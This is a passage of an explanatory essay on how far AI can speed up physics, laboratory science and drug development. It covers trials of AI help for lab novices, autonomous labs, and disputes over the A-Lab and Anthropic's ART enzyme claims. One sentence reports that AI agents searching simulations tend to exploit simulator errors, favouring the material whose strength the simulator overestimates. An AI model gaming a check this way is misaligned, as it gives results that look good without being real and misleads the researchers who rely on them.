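Claims about AI and fusion design have since become more ambitious. At a trade show in January 2026, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems said that a digital copy of SPARC would compress years of manual experimentation into weeks. This was a forecast by a company promoting its own project. Noahpinion relays a claim by Pushmeet Kohli, Google Cloud's chief scientist, that the Gemini model has enabled a breakthrough in reactor design. Neither claim comes with a measurement from a plasma showing how much time the AI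 saved, though a design can be an advance on paper without one.

### How far the sentence holds

Kelly's sentence is too strong as written, because physicists can learn new things from old data, cosmic rays and better calculations. It does hold in the narrower case where two theories predict the same result for every measurement anyone has made. More intelligence cannot show which one is right in that case, so someone has to measure something for which the theories predict different results.

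Many kinds of particle could account for the astronomical observations attributed to dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. Smarter physicists could discard the inconsistent proposals and find the cheapest measurement that would distinguish between the rest. That measurement might need only a small detector or an existing telescope. If it needed a collider with higher energy than the LHC, they would have to persuade governments to build one.

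The limit is stricter for fusion, because people want electricity from it as well as knowledge. A perfect theory of turbulence might let designers skip several experimental machines, but somebody would still have to build a reactor to generate any power.

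## Laboratory work: people who follow AI advice, and robots that run experiments

ITER's physicists have to wait for a machine, but most biologists and chemists already have the equipment for their next experiment. Preparing samples, running the test, and waiting for the result slow them down, and they often have to start again because something went wrong.

AI seems to be lengthening the queue for laboratory work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. But the result fits DeBardeleben's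 argument about abundant ideas and scarce instruments. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, also expect the backlog to move to the laboratory.

AI could shorten the queue by helping people to do experiments better, or by directing robots that do them instead.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on AI advice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

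The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, including measuring small amounts of liquid accurately and keeping cells alive. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that resembled part of a virologist's work, which Hong and colleagues chose because of concerns about biological weapons. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and materials themselves, and they could try as often as they liked. The people grading their samples did not know who had used AI.

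Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. For example, three independent tasks with a 40% chance each would give an overall chance of 6.4%, and raising each to 50% would almost double that to 12.5%. Yet Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

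The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with no benefit or even some harm, though a modest benefit is more likely. A very large benefit is unlikely, at least for these novices and models.

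Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't precisely measure the difficulty of laboratory work. But a good score on a biology test is a poor guide to how well someone will do in a laboratory.

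### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. An experienced biologist can tell from a glance through a microscope that a cell culture is unhealthy, but might struggle to describe what she saw. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests they needed to watch somebody do the work.

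*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found another explanation after researchers at SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The researchers looked at a task in which participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA they needed, then join them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.

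| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct product | 12 |

Success at the bench was 12 of 56 people (21%) on the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) on the new one. Some of the people excluded for starting with the wrong pieces would probably have failed anyway, so 41% may be too high. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure at a computer task that the AI should have been able to help with. The models often gave wrong advice, and it was hard for novices to notice.

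This kind of failure should become rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published one. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes running such trials every six months. This trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models during it.

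The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained staff, who are better at spotting a wrong answer and already have the manual skill. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, which scientists at the company Red Queen Bio then tested. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the starting procedure, but there was no comparison group of scientists working without AI. METR says trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

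R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which only 1% saw AI delivering value in laboratory work, compared with 54% in regulatory submissions and reports.

### The mirrors that nobody can explain

Tacit knowledge can belong to a whole company. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall, according to the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion. He says nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including the people who work there. Its employees use a vast number of small tricks, each employee knows different ones, and some don't realise they are using any. Smith argues that China would have stolen the method by now if it could be written down. That is plausible, but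 a thief would also need Zeiss's equipment and suppliers, so China's failure to copy the mirrors doesn't prove that tacit knowledge is the only obstacle.

Smith thinks AI could capture much of this skill. He suggests that American companies refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, could give workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would look for small improvements, the workers would try them, and the company would keep the ones that worked. He says this would depend more on handling a lot of data quickly than on raw intelligence.

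The idea fits one detail of the novice trial, where 40% of the AI group never showed the models an image. A model that could watch every step might have caught mistakes the novices didn't know they were making.

But a recording can only capture skills that the recorded workers have. Zeiss could use this method to preserve what its own staff know, if they agreed to wear the equipment. American refiners who recorded their own workers would not learn the tricks that Chinese refiners have developed over four decades. The Americans would have to rediscover those tricks in a working plant. Smith himself expects many of the attempts to fail, though AI could suggest better ones and notice small effects sooner.

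### A laboratory that chooses its own experiments

An autonomous laboratory repeatedly chooses an experiment, runs it, measures the result, and updates the plan. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one in which GPT-5 chose the experiments. They aimed to make protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. The mixture has so many ingredients that even an expert can hardly predict the effect of a small change.

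According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes as digital files, and a program checked that they made scientific sense and that the robots could carry them out. In Ginkgo's Boston laboratory, each piece of equipment stood on its own cart, and robotic arms and rails moved plates of tiny samples between carts. Instruments measured the results, and GPT-5 analysed them before writing the next batch.

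The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six months, or about 200 a day. The cost of a standard test protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 a gram, published in August 2025, to $422. Each litre of mixture yielded 27% more protein, which alone would have reduced the cost per gram by 21%. The rest of the saving came from cheaper mixtures.

It is harder to say how much of this GPT-5 did. During the runs, people only prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people also chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat, but they also switched to better DNA and a better cell extract at the same point. Without separate runs for each change,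 nobody can tell which mattered most.

GPT-5 was also working on a well-defined problem, with a fixed list of ingredients and a single number to improve. Most research involves more open choices about what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and graded their proposed next step against the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the grading criteria, and three other agents met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so an agent could lose marks for a good idea. Even so, poor judgement about what to try next seems to limit these systems, and better AI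 could improve that judgement without new equipment.

### The A-Lab dispute

An autonomous laboratory can also misinterpret its measurements. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

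Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues checked the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The software had predicted crystals in which each element had its own positions, but in the known compounds different elements can share a position, and the two kinds of crystal can produce similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

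The critics had few objections to the robots, which did mix and heat the powders. But if the software misidentifies a product, it will base the next experiment on that mistake, and a faster laboratory will repeat the mistake more often. AI developers are now testing whether their models can handle ordinary laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks for this purpose in November 2026, because earlier tests relied on images chosen for publication and could miss the ambiguity of everyday data.

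### What robots speed up

Robots can work at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stopped could do about four times as much as a person who spends 40 hours a week at the bench, even if both worked at the same speed. Robots are also more consistent. If they halve the random variation between runs, a researcher needs only a quarter as many repeats to measure an effect with the same precision.

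Some automated laboratories also collect more data from each run. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that makes quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in a continuous flow of chemicals. Older systems waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. This one keeps changing the mixture and takes a reading every half second, which gives at least ten times as much data. Anissimov hoped for this kind of gain in 2013, and researchers have now achieved it in fast chemistry.

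Running experiments in parallel doesn't remove the need to work in rounds. The Ginkgo laboratory tested its 36,000 recipes in six rounds, so GPT-5 had only five chances to learn from its results and try again. Living cells add a further delay, which Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts at hours to days. Some bacteria double in twenty minutes, but many human cells take about a day, so a researcher who needs ten doublings of those cells has to wait about ten days, however many robots she has. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project avoided this delay by using a mixture with no living cells.

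Somebody also has to get the samples into the machine. Robots handle liquids in standard plates very well, but a piece of tumour arrives in an irregular shape and may need careful cutting. It may also be the only piece available, and a laboratory can't test 36,000 treatments on a sample big enough for twenty. The Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that experiments with animals are much harder to automate. He also said automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Renting may help with the cost. Ginkgo now lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price for running it on its robots.

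Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations and existing records to rule out bad ideas before running experiments, but like Kelly, they don't think simulations can replace experiments. Existing records show which things occur together without proving that one causes the other. Simulations are also a problem when an AI agent runs the search, because agents are good at finding solutions that exploit errors in the simulator. An agent asked for the strongest material might find the one whose strength the simulator overestimates most.

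### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system, which the company named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. ART resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said he suspected that ART could lead to a new way of editing genes.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, a total of more than two years of agent time. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking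 enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. They had not yet published their work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He says the group used data from the same 2022 experiment that, in Anthropic's account, Claude found on its own.

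Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. The company told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's drafts reached the model, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial, and the company has not published the exact prompts it used.

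If the denial is true, Claude found in less than a day something that specialists had also found and considered worth years of study. That would be impressive even though the specialists were first. But Mestre's group may have spent much of its four years on other questions or on checking what it had found, so the result wouldn't show that Claude did four years of work in 21 hours. If the drafts did influence the model, the agents' search would be much weaker evidence of what AI can discover.

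Either way, the search relied on a great deal of laboratory work by other people. Researchers had collected and sequenced DNA from seawater, soil and other places, and had run the 2022 experiment. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic credits earlier research with identifying the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it as part of an unknown system. The company's scientists also did their own laboratory experiments after the search.

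A similar division of labour appears in OpenAI's recent work on brain disease, which Noahpinion describes. Thousands of agents analysed an atlas showing how switching off different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. OpenAI estimates that the same analysis would have taken people months to a year. Biologists first had to switch off the genes in mice to produce the data, and they will have to do further experiments to find out which of the agents' explanations are right.

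The work on ART has reached the same stage. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not show gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does for the virus. To find out, researchers could remove ART, see what changes, and test whether its parts can cut or copy DNA in a living cell.

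## Developing medicines: the years spent testing in people

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed their COVID-19 vaccine in two days. Chinese authorities released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January the designers had settled on the vaccine's sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. They then needed most of a year to make the vaccine, test it in people and get permission to use it.

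| Period in 2020 | Main work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | Design | 2 |
| 13 January to 7 February | Making the first batch for people | 25 |
| 7 February to 16 March | Checking the batch, preparing the first trial | 38 |
| 16 March to 27 July | Small trials, preparing the large one | 133 |
| 27 July to 30 November | Large trial | 126 |
| 30 November to 18 December | Regulator's review | 18 |

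Most of these dates come from testimony by Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*. The review ended with an emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. If the design had taken no time, authorisation would have come on 16 December instead of 18 December.

Two days was enough because others had already done the slow experiments. The vaccine carries mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a protein from the virus. The immune system then learns to attack that protein. Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, already knew which protein to use, and had tested other mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers.

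### Which steps got shorter

Developing a vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*. Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines saved much of that time by removing gaps between steps. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes a company that spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, a review that would normally have taken six months. Every company that began a large trial did so before its first small trial had finished, and some ran animal studies at the same time as human trials.

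Public money removed another delay. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Moderna could get up to $955 million of federal money for development, and in August it signed a contract to supply doses. It could therefore start large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and it delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of December. The contract did not shorten the trial, but doses were ready when it ended.

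The large trial was quick partly because the pandemic was getting worse. Researchers gave 30,420 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some to catch the virus in everyday life. They planned a first analysis after 53 cases, but BioPharma Dive reported that cases came faster than expected. When the independent monitors looked, there were 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group (NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020)). The groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. Moderna wanted 151 cases before applying for authorisation, and BioSpace's *Moderna’s COVID-19 Vaccine Interim Readout Suggests 94.5% Efficacy* notes that earlier estimates had put that in early 2021. If the infection rate had been half as high, even more intelligent researchers would have needed about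 twice as long to collect the same evidence.

Amodei thinks the FDA should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months, but he doesn't say when the two months would start. If they started with the design, they would have ended before any volunteer received Moderna's vaccine, because the first injection came on day 63. If they started with the large trial, they would have left little time to see an effect. The two doses were 28 days apart, and researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so the first 42 days could produce no usable cases. Approving the vaccines in two months would have meant accepting much weaker evidence, which might have been worth it in a pandemic.

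### From an idea to an approved drug

Most drugs are developed without $13 billion in funding or a pandemic. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used model of the normal process. The costs are for one candidate drug at each stage, in dollars of the time.

| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | $13.5 million | 51% |
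| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety, usually in fewer than 100 people | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in hundreds or thousands | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% |
| Application and review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years. If an AI could instantly find a perfect molecule and predict its effect on animals well enough to make animal tests unnecessary, the first two rows would disappear. That would leave eight years, making the process 1.7 times as fast. If regulators still required animal tests, nine years would remain.

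Other estimates are similar or higher. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) estimates in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Using data from 2011 to 2020, the trade association BIO and its partners found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval.

This calculation supports Kelly, but it assumes that trials stay as they are and measures only how long one drug takes.

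### More drugs from the same trials

About 12% of the drugs entering phase 1 reach patients, a figure found by multiplying the last four percentages in the table. If 1,000 drugs entered trials every year, about 117 a year would eventually win approval. If better design doubled the chance of passing phase 2, from 34% to 68%, that number would rise to 234, even though each trial would take as long as before.

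Kelly's argument leaves out how many of the drugs now in trials will work, which also matters to patients. He asks how soon an AI could produce a result, and for a new drug the answer is still many years. Fewer failures could also shorten the wait for a treatment for a particular disease, since companies often have to try one idea after another before something succeeds.

Better candidates could multiply approvals by at most about 8.5, because the success rate starts at 12% and cannot go above 100%. Money would probably run short before then. If twice as many drugs passed phase 2, companies would have to run twice as many phase 3 trials, which are the expensive ones. On Paul's figures, trials and review cost $592 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures. Doubling the phase 2 success rate lowers that to $436 million, so the same budget would buy only 36% more approvals. Running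 all the extra trials would take more money, which investors might well provide if their chances improved, and more patients.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-known test of whether AI can improve those chances. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's report that it took 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for safety tests, compared with the usual five or six years.

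The phase 2 results came out in June 2025, more than four years after Insilico had chosen its candidate. The trial gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging for a disease in which lungs usually only get worse. But that dose group had only 18 people, the trial was mainly meant to check safety, and 12 weeks is short for an illness that lasts years. A larger and longer trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

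Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues tallied the clinical trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase 1 trials, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2 trials, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The difference between the phases makes sense because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and chemists have a lot of data on that. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps with the disease, which is often unknown. If AI raised only the phase 1 success rate, from 54% to 88%, approvals would go up by a factor of 1.6.

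Few arguably AI-designed drugs have got through phase 3. The strongest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that came out of work by the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Computation did help to find it, but it still had to go through all three phases.

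An AI can save more time by finding a new use for an old drug. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors already knew a good deal about its safety, so it could go straight into large trials. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November.

The AI companies' announcements in 2026 are about much earlier stages. Noahpinion says that Anthropic has impressive preliminary results in drug discovery, that Claude seems to be enabling rapid progress towards a treatment for food allergies, and that OpenAI has a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease. The last refers to the agents' analysis of the mouse-brain atlas, from which OpenAI itself claims only new leads. These claims may prove right, but they come from the companies themselves, and a lead of this kind must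 still go through every stage in the table.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. His argument starts with basic discoveries rather than drugs. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He also thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, often on small budgets and often years after the discoveries first became possible.

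He cites CRISPR, which biologists found in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. Inattention surely caused some of that delay. But researchers also had to sequence enough viruses to notice that bits of CRISPR matched them, and then show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection. Someone much smarter reading the literature in 1990 would still have lacked those facts.

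Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. His forecast for medicine also depends on faster trials. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. Statistics partly support this, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to measure an effect twice as large. He expects the whole process to take about a year for a really good drug, with many drugs in development at once.

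The forecast depends heavily on testing taking only a year. If it still took eight, only drugs found in the first two years of a decade could reach patients within it, and researchers would have no time to use the results from one generation of drugs to design the next. At a year per drug, they would have time for several attempts. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* similarly concludes that Amodei's timetable requires much faster experiments and better data.

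Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take one year. Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to reform clinical trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug improves the chance of success, but the speed depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

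Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

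This is good evidence that a high success rate alone doesn't make trials short or attract investment. Long trials may not be the only reason for the low investment, though. Doctors already have cheap, effective osteoporosis drugs, so a company would have less reason to develop another one even if trials were quick.

In July 2026 Teslo argued more broadly that intelligence is often not what limits medicine. She points to "baby KJ", an American infant for whom scientists designed a personal gene therapy. They know how to do the same for other children but can't easily afford to, partly because regulations make manufacturing expensive. The UK's medicines regulator takes a similar view of many rare diseases, saying that the problem is increasingly testing, regulating, paying for and delivering treatments rather than a lack of scientific knowledge (MHRA, 2026).

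Teslo also cites Eroom's law in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the finding that the cost of developing a drug has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. Over 60 years that is a hundredfold increase, even though biology advanced enormously in that time. So more knowledge doesn't necessarily make drugs cheaper to develop. It can still help, however, and Teslo reports that the trend has eased in the last decade, partly because genetics has helped companies choose better targets.

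Amodei and Teslo both think trials are slower than they need to be, and both want more and better data from people. Without a deliberate effort to change the rules, Amodei expects drugs that work very well to get through the process quickly, while Teslo expects them to wait as long as other drugs. The COVID-19 vaccines support both views, because they did get through quickly, but governments had to spend billions and reorganise the process first.

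### What researchers in Vienna estimated

To estimate the limits, Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 measurements of how much AI or automation had sped up research, from 16 publications. From these they chose two scenarios: one in which current AI doubles the speed of all research work, and one in which a future AI makes thinking 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

They applied this to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. Current AI cuts the project to 19.5 months. The future AI cuts it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, with the three months of waiting taking up 83% of that time. If only the thinking gets faster, the project still takes just over a year.

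The answer depends heavily on the fixed wait being three months. If it were nine months, as it could easily be in a study on ageing mice, even the future AI would make the project only about four times as fast. The published speed-ups also tend to come from single tasks under good conditions, and from papers written to show off a new system.

The team then surveyed eight biologists who had led projects published in leading journals. The projects took six years on average, and 73% of that time went to tasks the team classified as thinking. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold speed-up in designing experiments was too optimistic, and seven of the eight thought the same about coming up with hypotheses and running experiments. The biologists found large gains in writing and publishing papers more believable. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools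 to be at least a moderate limit.

Eight people are too few to settle the question, and biologists may underestimate a technology they haven't used. But some of the time the study counts as thinking is spent waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite 17 weeks for peer review, though each reviewer works for only about six hours per round. An AI reviewer could remove most of that delay if journals accepted its judgement.

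The study covers research projects, not drug development. Its method would look much worse for drug development, because waiting for patients takes up far more than a twelfth of a drug's timeline.

### Ways to shorten a trial

One way to shorten a trial is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, such as whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that regulators accepted surrogates in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner increases investment by 7% to 23%.

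But a surrogate can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. An AI could find far more candidate surrogates than people have, but somebody has to show that improving one makes patients better off.

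Getting a surrogate measure accepted can take a long time even when the data exist. In work for the Institute for Progress, Teslo examined the 12-year attempt to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. She blames the delay on scattered data owned by different companies, a lack of funding and a slow approval process. Most of the time was spent reaching agreement, so the process could have been much shorter, and better bone science would hardly have helped.

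Researchers can also avoid waiting for infections by running a challenge trial, in which volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo and are then deliberately exposed to the disease. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based largely on one such trial. In 2021, British researchers exposed 36 volunteers to the coronavirus to learn how such trials might work, and about half became infected. At that rate, a vaccine trial with 60 people in each group would produce about 30 cases in the placebo group within weeks, enough to recognise a very good vaccine.

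A challenge trial would reveal much less about side effects. If none of 60 vaccinated people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, whereas if none of 15,000 does, the rate is unlikely to be above 0.02%. Challenge trials are also ethical only for diseases that doctors can treat or that pose little danger to the volunteers, and they can't be used for Alzheimer's disease because researchers have no way to induce it in people.

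Simulated patients could replace some of the real ones in a trial. A model trained on old trials might predict how each participant would have fared on placebo, so that fewer people needed to take it. Scientists discussed how to regulate such models at a British meeting, reported in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Regulating AI and computational models in clinical trials* (2025). A smaller placebo group would speed up recruitment, but researchers would still have to follow the patients taking the drug for just as long. Simulating the drug's effect as well is much harder, because a new drug has no old trials to train a model on.

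The last approach is to change the rules. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. Persuasion, an online magazine, reports that harm to patients has not increased in the 30 years Australia has used this system. The FDA is moving towards trials whose data it can follow in real time and is giving its reviewers AI tools, but *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) reports doubts about whether regulators can manage these changes.

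If discovery, animal tests and review took no time, and all three trial phases took half as long as they do now, a drug would need 3.25 years instead of 13.5, which is about four times faster. Most of the improvement over the eight-year figure would come from changes made by regulators and trial organisers.

### Why ageing is the hardest case

A drug that slows ageing would do very little at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, people who took it for one year would be biologically half a year younger than they would have been without it, and their risk of death would be about 4% lower. After ten years they would be five years younger, and the risk would be 35% lower.

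By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 170 deaths to reliably detect a 35% reduction in deaths, and about 17,000 to detect a 4% reduction. If 1% of participants die each year, 17,000 deaths in one year would take 1.7 million volunteers. Enrolling more people can therefore replace some of the waiting, but nobody is likely to fund a trial that large. Even that trial would not show whether the benefit lasts for twenty years, or whether the drug causes cancer in the fifteenth year.

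Amodei hopes that better animal models and simulations will help, and thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers discard useless drugs within months. But as with the heart drugs, a drug might change the marker without changing how long people live, and a simulation would be based on data from people who have not taken the drug. Two simulations might also fit every existing measurement, as rival theories in physics can. If they differ only in their predictions for the twentieth year, researchers would have to wait until then to find out which is right.

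People would not have to wait that long to use the drug. Regulators already approve some medicines on early evidence and require companies to keep studying them, and they could do the same for drugs against ageing. Millions of people might then take a drug for twenty years before anyone knew its long-term effects for certain.

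## AI research and its need for computing power

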